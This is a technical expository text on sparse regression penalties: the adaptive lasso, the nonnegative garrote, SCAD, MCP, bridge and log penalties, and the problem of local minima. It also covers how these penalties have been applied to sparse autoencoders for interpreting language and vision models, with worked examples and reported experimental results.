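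The theorem doesn't need the irrepresentable condition, which limits how well the relevant predictors can predict an irrelevant one. Zou tested this on three relevant predictors, each with a coefficient of 5.6, and one irrelevant predictor, with correlations that violate the condition. He checked whether at least one value of λ selected exactly the three relevant predictors. The lasso succeeded in 55% of datasets with 60 observations and a lot of noise, and in 53% of datasets with 300 observations and much less noise. The adaptive lasso, with γ chosen by cross-validation, succeeded in 67% of the smaller datasets and 100% of the larger ones.

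The adaptive lasso does not always predict better than the lasso. Zou ran simulations with 20 observations and eight predictors, three of them relevant, and measured squared prediction error in units of the noise variance. At a signal-to-noise ratio of about 21, the median error was 0.26 for the adaptive lasso and 0.41 for the lasso, but at a ratio of 0.59 it was 0.34 for the adaptive lasso and 0.28 for the lasso. When all eight predictors had small equal effects, the adaptive lasso had no clear advantage at any noise level and did worse when the noise was strong. A weak signal makes the first estimates unreliable, so the weights partly reflect noise.

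### One coefficient, and Breiman's garrote

With orthogonal columns, each coefficient again has a problem of its own. If z is its least-squares value, the adaptive lasso picks the b that minimises

½(z − b)² + λ|b|/|z|^γ.

This is soft thresholding with λ/|z|^γ in place of λ. For γ = 1 and positive z, the result is

b = z − λ/z if z > √λ, and b = 0 otherwise.

The shrinkage λ/z approaches zero as z grows. For the running example with λ = 1, the adaptive lasso returns 0.83, 2.1 and 3.75. The table adds two other exponents. When λ = 1, all three exponents give a threshold of 1.

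| Least squares | Lasso | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 1.06 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.87 | 2.10 | 2.34 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.50 | 3.75 | 3.94 |

This doesn't contradict the earlier result that no convex penalty with a given threshold shrinks the nonzero coefficients less than L1 does, because that result assumes a fixed penalty, and here the penalty depends on the data. That dependence also makes the estimate more sensitive to small changes in the data. A fixed convex penalty never magnifies a change in z, but the rule z − 1/z has slope 1 + 1/z², so just above the threshold, a small change in z moves the estimate by almost twice as much.

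The adaptive rule's mean squared errors lie between those calculated earlier for the soft and hard rules. With λ = 1, γ = 1 and noise of standard deviation 1, the error is 0.33 when the true coefficient is 0, 1.45 when it is 2, and 1.05 when it is 8. Unlike hard thresholding, the adaptive rule is continuous.

Leo Breiman had arrived at the same rule in 1995 with the *nonnegative garrote*. It also starts from least squares, but then multiplies each estimate by a factor cⱼ that it chooses to minimise

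½‖y − Σⱼ xⱼβ̂ⱼcⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ cⱼ, with every cⱼ ≥ 0,

where xⱼ is the j-th column of X. For orthogonal columns, the best factor is 1 − λ/z², or zero if that is negative. In the running example the factors are 0.56, 0.84 and 0.94, and multiplying them by 1.5, 2.5 and 4 gives 0.83, 2.1 and 3.75 again.

Zou shows that the match almost holds for correlated columns too. Substituting βⱼ = cⱼβ̂ⱼ turns the garrote into the adaptive lasso with γ = 1 and an added constraint that no coefficient may have the opposite sign to its first estimate. He uses this to prove that the garrote also selects the right predictors in large samples.

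### Repeating the reweighting

If one round of weights helps, the second estimate could supply better weights for a third. Candès, Wakin and Boyd proposed such a scheme in 2008 for recovering sparse signals. It starts with equal weights, which gives the ordinary lasso, and then repeatedly solves a weighted problem with

wⱼ = 1/(|βⱼ| + ε),

where βⱼ comes from the previous round. The small constant ε keeps the weight of a zero coefficient finite, so the coefficient can return in a later round.

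In the running example with ε = 0.1, the lasso estimates of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 give weights of 1.67, 0.63 and 0.32. The first weight exceeds the first coefficient's value before shrinkage, 1.5, so that coefficient becomes zero. The other two rise over a few rounds and settle at 2.03 and 3.74. Repeating the procedure raises the threshold from 1 to 1.9, because a coefficient just above the old threshold comes out small, gets a larger weight in the next round and shrinks further. The weights are the slopes of log(|βⱼ| + ε) with respect to |βⱼ|, so the procedure approximates this concave penalty with a series of weighted lasso problems.

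### Moderate coefficients and unreliable intervals

Like other methods with the oracle property, the adaptive lasso performs poorly on coefficients close to zero. Pötscher and Schneider (2008), in *On the Distribution of the Adaptive LASSO Estimator*, work out the extent of this weakness for γ = 1 and orthogonal columns. The problem then reduces to estimating one mean θ from n observations with variance 1. The estimate is ȳ − μ²/ȳ if the sample average ȳ satisfies |ȳ| > μ, where μ is a threshold, and zero otherwise.

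Suppose n is one million and the threshold μ is 0.01, ten times the standard deviation of ȳ. Like Hodges' estimator, this one almost always returns zero when θ is well below the threshold, but it also shrinks estimates above the threshold. If θ is 0.02, the estimate is almost always nonzero but averages 0.015, a bias of five standard deviations. When μ is tuned so that the probability of identifying true zeros approaches one as n grows, the worst-case error shrinks only as fast as μ, which is slower than the usual rate of 1/√n. Lowering the threshold to a fixed multiple of 1/√n restores the usual rate, but irrelevant predictors are then selected with positive probability however large the sample.

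Pötscher and Schneider argue that to defend the oracle property by assuming every coefficient is either exactly zero or large, one has to exclude far more than the values that are hard to tell from zero. In the example, the bias falls to one standard deviation only at θ = 0.1, ten times the threshold, so the assumption would have to exclude every nonzero value up to some way beyond that. The estimator easily recognises most of these values as nonzero, but it estimates them less accurately than the oracle would.

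They also prove that nobody can reliably estimate the estimator's distribution, which a confidence interval requires. Suppose we want the probability that the estimation error, in units of 1/√n, is below some value. When the method is tuned to find zeros with certainty, any consistent estimate of that probability is wrong by nearly ½ in large samples for some θ within a few standard deviations of zero. The theorem also covers the bootstrap. Zou gives a formula for standard errors that worked well in his simulation. For a coefficient of 3, the average estimated standard error was 0.152 and the true one was 0.153. But all the nonzero coefficients in that simulation were about nine or more standard errors from zero, where the problem hardly arises. The formula also gives a standard error of zero for every coefficient that the method drops.

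### Adaptive weights in a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has no first estimate to build weights from, and running two fits for every token would be slow. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore compute the weights during training from a running average of each latent's activation. Their *adaptive elastic net SAE* minimises

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ + λ₂‖z‖²

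on average over tokens, with

wᵢ = (reference/average activation of latent i)^γ.

The reference is the mean of the highest 5% of these averages, so the weights don't depend on the overall scale of the activations. Limits of 0.01 and 10 keep the weights from becoming extreme. The added term λ₂‖z‖² comes from the elastic net, a regression method that combines the L1 and ridge penalties.

A latent that is inactive early in training has a low average, which raises its penalty weight and can keep it inactive. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore delay the adaptive weights. In their experiments on Pythia-70M, all weights stayed at one for the first 4,000 training steps and moved to their adaptive values over the next 2,000.

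Their main concern is dead latents, which never activate, rather than shrinkage. They argue that when dictionary vectors overlap strongly, a small change in the input can change the ideal L1 code abruptly, and a one-layer encoder can't reproduce those changes. The L2 term adds curvature of 2λ₂ in every direction, which limits how quickly the ideal code can change with the input.

They compared the method with TopK SAEs, using 4,096 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M and 131,072 latents on layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Explained variance is the share of the activation vectors' variation that the reconstructions capture.

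| Model and approximate number of active latents | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, adaptive elastic net | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, adaptive elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia-70M, 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Pythia-70M, 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
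| Llama 3.1 8B, 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

The adaptive elastic net produced fewer dead latents in five of the six comparisons, but TopK reconstructed the activations better in all six, and by a wide margin on Llama. The advantage in dead latents is partly due to the researchers training TopK without the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues use to revive dead latents. They left it out to equalise the computation and to see how each method performs without help. With that loss, TopK would probably have had fewer dead latents. However, the TopK SAEs on Llama contained pairs of dictionary vectors with a cosine similarity of 1.000, so some of the surviving latents were duplicates.

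Chaudhry and colleagues also trained an adaptive lasso SAE, which has the adaptive weights but no L2 term, and it often failed. On synthetic data with nearly orthogonal dictionary vectors, it settled near the true number of active latents. But when the vectors had an expected cosine similarity of about 0.9, most settings collapsed to fewer than two active latents per input, instead of the true 16. Many settings also collapsed on Pythia-70M. The L2 term alone wasn't enough either, because the plain elastic net left more than 200 latents active on Pythia-70M. The researchers attribute the collapse to the missing curvature, but the feedback between low averages and high weights could also contribute.

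Chaudhry and colleagues explain the effect of the weights in two incompatible ways. When presenting the method, they write that consistently active latents get small weights, which removes most of their shrinkage. When discussing the results, they write that highly active latents get a larger penalty, which keeps them from dominating. The average activation is in the denominator of the formula and γ is positive, so a more active latent always has a smaller weight, as the first account says. The second account gets the direction wrong, so it can't explain why the method uses more of its latents. The L2 term is a more likely explanation, since it favours spreading a contribution over several overlapping latents.

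Even the first account overstates how small the weights become. The researchers used γ = 0.5 on Llama, so a latent would need an average 10,000 times the reference to get a weight of 0.01. No latent can have an average that large, because the reference is itself a mean over about 6,550 latents. Only latents above the reference have weights below one, and they make up less than 5% of the dictionary.

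### How much shrinkage remained

With about 128 active latents on Pythia-70M, the adaptive elastic net's reconstructions retained 0.876 of the inputs' magnitude, compared with 0.954 for TopK. These ratios compare the summed absolute entries of x̂ and x, not the latent activations. As with the earlier length ratios, both shrinkage and missed features lower them, and even TopK falls short of one. The difference between the two methods is more informative than either ratio alone, but the adaptive elastic net also explained less variance, so it may have missed more features.

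The L2 term could account for much of the difference. For an isolated feature of strength g, the activation that minimises the loss is

a = (g − λ₁w)/(1 + 2λ₂),

so the L2 term shrinks by a fixed proportion, and adaptive weights do nothing to correct that. Chaudhry and colleagues settled on λ₂ = 0.0001. Taken literally, this makes the denominator 1.0002, which is harmless.

But the loss as printed is probably not the one they trained with. Their ordinary L1 SAE lost about 25% of the magnitude with some 22 active latents, on inputs rescaled to a length of √512, or about 22.6. A typical active latent would have had to lose roughly 1, but the largest L1 penalty strength they tried was 0.05. Averaging the squared error over the 512 entries of x, as many SAE researchers do, would explain the discrepancy, because it makes both penalties count 512 times as much relative to the error. The denominator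 would then be 1.10, and an isolated latent would lose 9% to the L2 term, or 5% if the code also leaves out the ½. That is close to the gap between 0.876 and 0.954. The L1 term also shrinks activations, and separating the two effects would require comparing several values of λ₂ at the same number of active latents.

### One weight for all tokens

In regression, each coefficient's weight comes from the same dataset as the coefficient, but the running average gives each SAE latent one weight for all tokens. The penalty therefore still subtracts a constant from a latent's activations, as in an ordinary L1 SAE. The weights can only shift shrinkage from some latents to others.

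They also shift it by an amount that depends on both how strongly and how often a latent fires. A latent that fires at 10 on 0.1% of tokens and one that fires at 0.1 on 10% of tokens both average 0.01, so they get the same weight. The adaptive lasso would treat them very differently, because a coefficient of 10 is easy to tell from zero and one of 0.1 may not be. If λ₁w is 0.2 for both latents, the first loses 2% of its strength and the second is set to zero. Averaging only over the tokens on which a latent fires would give the two different weights.

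This scheme penalises rare latents most, even when they activate strongly. Chaudhry and colleagues expect specific concepts such as proper nouns to appear only once in several million tokens, so they use a long averaging period to keep the averages of such latents from decaying to zero. But a rare latent's average is low even when measured perfectly, so its penalty is high. With γ = 0.5, the weight reaches its upper limit of 10 when the average falls to a hundredth of the reference.

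The oracle theorem also means something different for SAEs. In the version Chaudhry and colleagues prove, the "support" is the set of latents that are ever active across the data, not the set active on a given token. The theorem assumes that the L1 penalty vanishes for every latent in that set, so the ideal code in the limit is a ridge fit with non-negative activations, and no L1 penalty limits how many of these latents are active at once. Regression doesn't have this problem, because there is only one dataset for a predictor to be relevant to. An SAE needs something to discourage generally useful latents from activating on tokens where they aren't relevant.

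### Penalising only the latents that lose

Penalty weights that vary from token to token are closer to the original adaptive lasso. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) adds such a penalty to TopK SAEs, without citing the adaptive lasso. For each input, the penalty gives a weight of zero to the k selected latents and a weight of one to the other latents' activations before selection. Latents that are not selected for any input in the current training batch also have a weight of zero.

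Suppose a token has inner products of 0.6, 1.5, 2.5 and 4 with four orthogonal decoder columns, and k = 2. The SAE outputs 2.5 and 4 at full size, and the penalty pushes down 0.6 and 1.5, provided that other inputs in the batch select those latents. Since TopK already sets these two to zero, the penalty doesn't directly affect the reconstruction. It trains the encoder to respond less to inputs on which a latent isn't among the strongest.

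Jacquier and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on image embeddings from three vision models (CLIP, SigLIP2 and a supervised vision transformer), using two image collections and k set to 32, 64 or 128. They measured interpretability with a *monosemanticity score*, the average similarity between the images that activate a latent, weighted by how strongly they activate it. The off-support penalty raised the mean score in all 18 combinations and changed the explained variance by at most 0.005. The smallest gain was from 0.586 to 0.594 for SigLIP2, and the largest was from 0.346 to 0.474 for the vision transformer, both with k = 32 on ImageNet.

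The researchers chose the penalty strength that scored highest on validation data without worsening reconstruction, and they measured image similarity with the same model that produced the embeddings. However, an independent check using ImageNet labels supports the result. For the vision transformer with k = 32, the average share of a latent's activating images that belonged to their most common class rose from 24% to 38%.

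Two comparisons show that the zero weights matter. When the penalty also covered the selected latents, reconstruction worsened much faster as the penalty grew, and the best monosemanticity score was lower. When it covered latents that no input in the batch selected, many of them died. For CLIP on Open Images with k = 32, the number of dead latents rose from 40 to 2,514. Such latents get no signal from the reconstruction error, so nothing counteracts the penalty. The same feedback made the adaptive elastic net SAE need a warm-up.

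Jacquier and colleagues also tested a penalty on the ratio ‖a‖₁/‖a‖₂, where a holds the activations before the selection. They again left out latents that were not selected for any input in the batch. The ratio is 1 when one latent is active and √m when m latents are equally active. Doubling every activation leaves the ratio unchanged, so the penalty does not push the activations as a whole towards zero.

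However, the ratio favours unequal activations. It rises with activations below ‖a‖₂²/‖a‖₁ and falls with those above, so penalising it shrinks the small ones and enlarges the large ones. In the running example, the threshold is 24.5/8, or about 3.1. Minimising half the squared error plus the ratio, with λ = 1, gives coefficients of 1.39, 2.46 and 4.06, so the largest ends up slightly too large. The trained SAEs showed the same pattern. For CLIP with k = 64, the largest activation was on average well above that of the unpenalised SAE, and the others fell off faster.

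The ratio penalty raised explained variance in all 18 combinations, by up to 0.024, but it mostly improved monosemanticity less than the off-support penalty did, and hardly at all for SigLIP2 on ImageNet. It was more useful when the researchers kept fewer latents at inference than in training, because reconstruction error then rose less than with plain TopK. It also improved the accuracy of an image classifier given only the few largest activations of each image. The off-support penalty had little effect in either test because it leaves the selected activations almost unchanged.

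## Penalties that flatten out: SCAD, MCP and their relatives

The adaptive lasso requires a first estimate to determine which coefficients to penalise less. A *concave penalty* does this in a single fit, because its slope falls as the coefficient grows. Under the L1 penalty, raising a coefficient from 10 to 11 adds as much to the penalty as raising it from 0 to 1. Under a concave penalty, the increase from 10 to 11 adds less, and under some it adds nothing.

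### Three demands on a penalty

The standard argument for such penalties comes from Fan and Li's 2001 paper *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties*, which lists three properties an estimator should have. It should be nearly unbiased for large coefficients, set small estimates to exactly zero, and change continuously with the data.

With orthogonal columns, each requirement becomes a condition on the slope of the penalty. If z > 0 is the least-squares value of a coefficient and P is the penalty, the estimate is the b that minimises ½(z − b)² + P(b). For positive b, the derivative of this objective is b + P′(b) − z.

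- Near-unbiasedness holds if P′(b) is zero for large b, because the derivative then vanishes at b = z.
- Sparsity holds if b + P′(b) stays above some positive number for all positive b. When z is below that number, the objective rises all the way from zero, so the estimate is zero.
- Continuity holds if b + P′(b) is smallest at b = 0. If it is smallest somewhere else, the estimate jumps from zero to a positive value as z grows.

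For the L1 penalty, b + P′(b) is b + λ, which is smallest at zero, where it equals λ. The lasso is therefore sparse and continuous, but the slope of its penalty never reaches zero. For ridge regression the sum is b + 2λb, which comes arbitrarily close to zero, so ridge isn't sparse.

No convex penalty can meet the first two demands together, giving exact zeros without biasing the large coefficients. By the earlier slope argument, a convex penalty that sets all values up to λ to zero also shrinks every nonzero coefficient by at least λ.

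### SCAD and MCP

Fan and Li's own penalty, *SCAD* (smoothly clipped absolute deviation), starts with the slope of the L1 penalty and then lets it fall in a straight line to zero:

P′(b) = λ for 0 < b ≤ λ,
P′(b) = (aλ − b)/(a − 1) for λ < b ≤ aλ,
P′(b) = 0 for b > aλ.

The constant a must be greater than 2 to keep the estimate continuous. Setting the gap z − b equal to the slope at b, as for the lasso, gives the threshold rule. Up to z = 2λ it is soft thresholding. Between 2λ and aλ, solving z − b = (aλ − b)/(a − 1) gives

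b = ((a − 1)z − aλ)/(a − 2),

and above aλ the estimate is z itself.

Most users set *a* = 3.7. Fan and Li chose this value by assuming a normal distribution for the true coefficient and computing the average squared error for various values of *a*. The error was lowest near 3.7 when there were fewer than 100 coefficients, but it didn't depend much on *a*. In their simulations, 3.7 worked about as well as choosing *a* from the data.

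The *minimax concave penalty* (MCP), which Zhang (2010), in *Nearly Unbiased Variable Selection Under Minimax Concave Penalty*, introduced, lets the slope start falling at once:

P′(b) = λ − b/γ for 0 < b ≤ γλ, and P′(b) = 0 for b > γλ.

For γ greater than 1, solving z − b = λ − b/γ gives

b = γ(z − λ)/(γ − 1) for λ < z ≤ γλ,

with b = 0 below this range and b = z above it. As γ grows without limit, MCP turns into the L1 penalty, and as γ approaches zero it behaves like an L0 penalty.

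Zhang chose this shape because it is the least concave one possible. Any slope that falls from λ at the origin to zero at γλ must somewhere fall at a rate of at least 1/γ, and a straight line never falls faster than that. SCAD's slope stays at λ until the coefficient's size reaches λ, then falls over a shorter interval, at a rate of 1/(a − 1). When both penalties are flat beyond 3.7λ, the rates are 0.27 for MCP and 0.37 for SCAD.

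The running example shows how the two rules treat different coefficients. The last column belongs to the square-root penalty λ√|b|.

| Least squares | Lasso | SCAD, a = 3.7 | MCP, γ = 3 | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 or 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.79 | 2.25 | 2.16 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.74 |

### Bridge penalties, the log penalty and firm thresholding

The square root is one of the *bridge penalties* λ|b|^q. For q below 1 they are concave on each side of zero, and their slope λqb^(q−1) falls towards zero without reaching it. The bias therefore fades as the coefficient grows but never disappears.

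These penalties do not give an estimate that is continuous in z. The table entry is "0 or 1" because, for z = 1.5 and λ = 1, the objective equals 1.125 at both b = 0 and b = 1. A slightly smaller z gives an estimate of 0, and a slightly larger one gives an estimate just above 1. Fan and Li point out that a bridge penalty gives both exact zeros and a continuous estimate only when q = 1.

The log penalty λ log|b| has slope λ/b. It falls to minus infinity at zero, so without modification it would set every coefficient to zero. Users either add a small constant inside the logarithm, as in the repeated reweighting of Candès and colleagues, or replace the penalty with a straight-line approximation.

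In 1997, Gao and Bruce proposed *firm thresholding*, which specifies the thresholding rule directly instead of deriving it from a penalty. The rule sets values below a lower threshold to zero, leaves values above an upper threshold unchanged, and joins the two pieces with a straight line. When the columns are orthogonal, MCP gives exactly this rule, with thresholds λ and γλ.

### The cost for medium-sized coefficients

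A continuous rule that sets small values of z to zero and adds no bias to large ones must rise faster than z in between. The MCP estimate in the example rises by 1.5 for every unit of z between its thresholds, so it magnifies the noise there. The next table gives the mean squared error of each rule when the noise has standard deviation 1 and λ = 1.

| True β | Soft | SCAD, a = 3.7 | MCP, γ = 3 | Hard |
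|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.59 | 1.83 | 1.66 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.51 | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

SCAD is almost as good as soft thresholding for a coefficient of zero and as good as hard thresholding for a very large one. But at a true value of 2, both concave rules do worse than soft or hard thresholding, because they still have some bias and also magnify the noise. Fan and Li found that SCAD compared well with both soft and hard thresholding, but they used a different λ for each rule so that all rules gave the same estimate at 3.

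Their regression simulations show a similar dependence on the noise. With 40 observations and eight predictors, three of them relevant, they divided each method's error by that of least squares. When the noise had a standard deviation of 3, the median ratio was 63% for the lasso and 69% for SCAD. At a standard deviation of 1, the lasso stayed at 63% and SCAD fell to 47%. Least squares using only the three relevant predictors would have reached 33%.

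### Several minima

Without convexity, the objective can have several local minima, and an algorithm may stop at a bad one. This can happen with the three correlated predictors from earlier sections. The first predictor is irrelevant and has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the other two, whose true coefficients are 2, and the data have no noise. The example uses MCP with λ = 0.6 and γ = 3, so the penalty is flat for coefficients beyond 1.8 in absolute value.

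The true coefficients (0, 2, 2) and the wrong ones (2.4, 0, 0) are both local minima. At (0, 2, 2), the fit is perfect and the penalty is flat for both nonzero coefficients. The residual is zero, so the irrelevant predictor's coefficient stays at zero. At (2.4, 0, 0), only the irrelevant predictor is in the model. Its inner product with the response is 0.6 × 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4, which is above 1.8, so the penalty doesn't shrink its coefficient. Each relevant predictor then has an inner product of 2 − 0.6 × 2.4 = 0.56 with the residual, just below the threshold of 0.6, so its coefficient stays at zero. The true solution has the lower objective, 1.08 compared with 1.66, but no small step from (2.4, 0, 0) reduces the objective.

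*Coordinate descent*, a common algorithm for these penalties, can end at either point. It updates one coefficient at a time by applying the threshold rule to the inner product of that predictor with the part of the response that the other predictors don't explain. If it starts from zero and updates the first predictor's coefficient first, that coefficient goes to 2.4 and stays there, but if it begins with the second or third predictor, it finds the true coefficients.

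A larger γ removes the false minimum but shrinks the relevant coefficients. The objective is convex if the squared error curves upward by more than 1/γ in every direction. Here the curvature is lowest in a direction that raises the first coefficient and lowers the other two, where it is 1 − 0.6√2, or about 0.15. With γ = 7 the objective is convex, and its only minimum is (0, 1.63, 1.63). The irrelevant predictor still has a coefficient of zero, but the other two coefficients are each 0.37 too small. Even with this larger γ, MCP improves on the lasso, which returns 0.43, 1.14 and 1.14 with the same λ.

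When there are more predictors than observations, the squared error is flat in some directions and no γ makes the whole objective convex. Zhang therefore uses a weaker condition, *sparse convexity*, which requires the objective to be convex only within models that use at most a set number of predictors. There cannot then be two different sparse solutions that together use no more than that number. Among penalties with the same threshold and the same flat region, MCP is the least concave, so it satisfies the condition most often.

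Zhang also proposes an algorithm that starts from zero coefficients and follows a continuous path of solutions as the penalty changes. He proves that, with high probability, it returns exactly the least-squares fit on the true support. The proof assumes bounds on how strongly small groups of predictors overlap, and that every nonzero coefficient exceeds γ times the penalty strength by a margin for noise. It doesn't assume the irrepresentable condition, which the lasso nearly requires. The three-predictor example violates that condition, but the true coefficients are still among MCP's solutions.

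One of his simulations had 300 observations and 200 predictors, which came in correlated groups of ten. The nonzero coefficients were all the same size, about 8.7 times the noise in a single inner product. The table gives the share of 100 datasets in which each method, at its best penalty strength, selected exactly the right predictors.

| Relevant predictors | Lasso | SCAD | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
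| 10 | 88% | 92% | 98% |
| 20 | 44% | 70% | 97% |
| 40 | 1% | 45% | 83% |

SCAD was at a disadvantage only in selecting predictors. At the penalty strengths best for estimation, with 20 relevant predictors, the average squared error was 0.080 for SCAD, 0.082 for MCP and 0.287 for the lasso. Equal coefficients well above the noise favour both concave penalties, because none of them falls in the range where these penalties do badly.

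### One step is a weighted lasso

Zou and Li (2008), in *One-Step Sparse Estimates in Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood Models*, reduce the concave problem to a series of lasso problems. Their *local linear approximation* replaces the penalty on each coefficient by its tangent at the current estimate. Up to a constant, the tangent is P′(|β̂ⱼ|)·|βⱼ|, so each round solves

minimise ½‖y − Xβ‖² + Σⱼ P′(|β̂ⱼ|)·|βⱼ|,

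where β̂ comes from the round before. This is a weighted lasso, like the second step of the adaptive lasso.

A concave curve lies below its tangents. The approximate objective is therefore never lower than the true one, and the two agree at the current estimate. Any step that lowers the approximation must lower the true objective as well. Zou and Li prove that the tangent is the closest to the penalty of all convex functions that stay above it and touch it at the current estimate. Fan and Li had used a quadratic approximation, which turns each round into a ridge regression. Ridge regression doesn't produce exact zeros, so their algorithm had to delete very small coefficients explicitly, and a deleted coefficient could never return.

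In the example with γ = 3, starting from the lasso solution avoids the false minimum. The lasso coefficients 0.43, 1.14 and 1.14 give weights of 0.46, 0.22 and 0.22. The first round returns (0, 1.78, 1.78), and the third reaches the true coefficients.

Zou and Li recommend stopping after one round if the first estimate is good. With least squares as the first estimate, one round of SCAD gives 0.69, 2.06 and 4 in the running example, and further rounds move the estimates towards the full SCAD solution of 0.5, 1.79 and 4. One round of the log penalty has weights λ/|β̂ⱼ|, so it is exactly the adaptive lasso with exponent 1. A bridge penalty with exponent q gives the adaptive lasso with exponent 1 − q, after rescaling λ. Stopping after one round also removes the discontinuity of these penalties, because the weights change smoothly with the first estimate as long as it isn't zero.

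They tested this on 1,000 datasets with 50 observations and 12 predictors, three of them relevant. One-step SCAD selected exactly the right predictors 77% of the time, compared with 68% for SCAD with Fan and Li's algorithm and 56% for the one-step log penalty. In a logistic regression with 200 observations, one-step SCAD did worse than SCAD with Fan and Li's algorithm (57% against 71%), and an exhaustive subset search reached 80%. One step takes little computation and is often good enough, but these results don't show that it is the better estimator in general. *Discussion* (2008), a published comment on the paper, favours procedures of one or several steps for complex data.

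### When any local minimum will do

Fan and Li proved that SCAD has the oracle property, which it owes to its penalty flattening out. As λ falls towards zero, every nonzero coefficient eventually lies beyond aλ, where the penalty is flat and causes no shrinkage. If λ falls more slowly than the noise in the estimates, the penalty still removes the irrelevant predictors. The lasso can't remove them while keeping its bias below the noise, because its bias is proportional to λ.

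But the theorem only shows that some local minimum has this property. Huang and Xie (2007) note that it doesn't cover the overall minimum, and it gives no way to recognise the right local minimum among several. The original theorem also assumed a fixed number of parameters. Fan and Peng (2004), in *Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood with a Diverging Number of Parameters*, let the number grow with the sample size n, but according to Zhang it must grow more slowly than the cube root of n, or even more slowly, depending on the assumptions. In their *Rejoinder* (2008) to comments on the one-step method, Zou and Li describe that method and Zhang's sparse convexity as two ways to use convexity to get around the problem of multiple local minima.

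Loh and Wainwright (2013), in *Regularized M-estimators with Nonconvexity*, show that under suitable conditions every local minimum lies about as close to the true coefficients as the noise allows, so it doesn't matter which one an algorithm finds. The result covers every stationary point, meaning every point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum.

Their main condition on the penalty is that adding a quadratic term ½μb² makes it convex for some μ, which limits how concave it can be. For SCAD, μ = 1/(a − 1) is enough, and for MCP, μ = 1/γ. The slope at zero must also be finite, which excludes the bridge penalties. With an infinite slope at zero, the penalty on a small enough step away from zero always exceeds the gain in fit, so setting every coefficient to zero is a local minimum however strong the signal. The squared error must also curve upward enough in directions that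 are close to sparse, since it can't do so in every direction when there are more predictors than observations. They also restrict the search to coefficient vectors with a bounded L1 norm.

Loh and Wainwright ran their algorithm from different starting points on a simulated logistic regression with the SCAD penalty, and it reached different solutions that were all about equally close to the true coefficients. The three-predictor example with γ = 3 behaves differently because its curvature of 0.15 is too small to offset the penalty's concavity of 0.33. Whether local minima matter therefore depends on how strongly the predictors overlap, and dictionaries with many more vectors than dimensions have a lot of overlap.

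### Concave penalties in learned dictionaries

Dictionary learning used concave penalties before SCAD existed. One of the penalties Olshausen and Field tried on natural images in 1996 was log(1 + z²), where z is now an entry of the code. Its slope, 2z/(1 + z²), is highest at z = 1 and falls towards zero for larger values, so the penalty hardly shrinks strong activations. But the slope is also zero at z = 0, so the penalty shrinks small values without setting them to exactly zero, and it fails Fan and Li's sparsity demand.

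In 2024, SAE researchers tried concave penalties again, this time to reduce shrinkage. The first was Anthropic's *tanh penalty*, λ Σ tanh(zᵢ), which Jermyn and colleagues described in February. Tanh has slope 1 at zero and levels off at 1, so the penalty on any latent can't exceed λ. Riggs and Brinkmann proposed the square-root penalty λ Σ √zᵢ and also removed the features with the lowest activations. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) penalized powers zᵢ^p and lowered p during training.

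The best activations for the running example, with λ = 1 and half the squared error as before, are:

| Penalty on each latent | Input 1.5 | Input 2.5 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(1 + z²) | 0.61 | 1.60 | 3.47 |
| tanh(z) | 1.19 | 2.47 | 4.00 |
| √z | 0 or 1 | 2.16 | 3.74 |
| z^0.2 | 1.34 | 2.40 | 3.93 |

The tanh penalty comes closest to SCAD and MCP. It sets inputs up to λ to zero, and its output varies continuously with the input as long as λ is below about 1.3. But tanh flattens out at around 2 whatever λ is, while MCP flattens out at γλ. Changing the units of the activations therefore changes the tanh penalty's effect, and rescaling λ can't compensate as it can with L1.

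Concave penalties also change which codes are penalized least. Suppose two latents have the same decoder direction and their activations sum to 4. The L1 penalty is 4λ however the activation is split between them. The square-root penalty is 2λ if only one latent is active and 2.83λ if they share the activation equally, so it discourages duplicate latents, which L1 does not. However, an activation of 4 has a penalty of 4λ under L1 and only about λ under tanh, so tanh does much less to discourage latents that are strongly active on a large share of tokens. Such latents are a concern because they are unlikely to represent one specific concept.

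An informal test on a small model trained on Othello games gives a hint of this. The penalty was a smoothed count of the active latents, which also flattens out for large activations. In the best SAE, 38 of 180 facts about the board had a latent that classified them well, compared with 29 under L1. But about a third of that SAE's activations were above 1, so it was not very sparse. The search for settings was partly intuitive, so neither number is strong evidence about the penalty in general.

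### Lowering the exponent during training

The method of Karvonen and colleagues, *p-annealing*, has the best evidence of the three from 2024. At training step s the penalty is

λₛ Σᵢ zᵢ^(pₛ).

The exponent stays at 1 for the first 10,000 steps and then falls linearly to 0.2 by the end of training. In early experiments that used a low exponent from the start, training tended to get stuck in poor local optima. Starting with L1 brings the SAE near a reasonable solution, much as the lasso gives the local linear approximation a good starting point. Karvonen and colleagues took the idea from compressed sensing, a field that recovers sparse signals from few measurements.

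Changing the exponent also changes the size of the penalty. An activation of 0.01 contributes 0.01 at p = 1 and 0.40 at p = 0.2. To keep the total roughly constant, the method multiplies λₛ after each change by the ratio of the old penalty to the new one, computed on recent batches. With a fixed λ, the penalty was far too weak at the start, and the result was worse than with a constant exponent.

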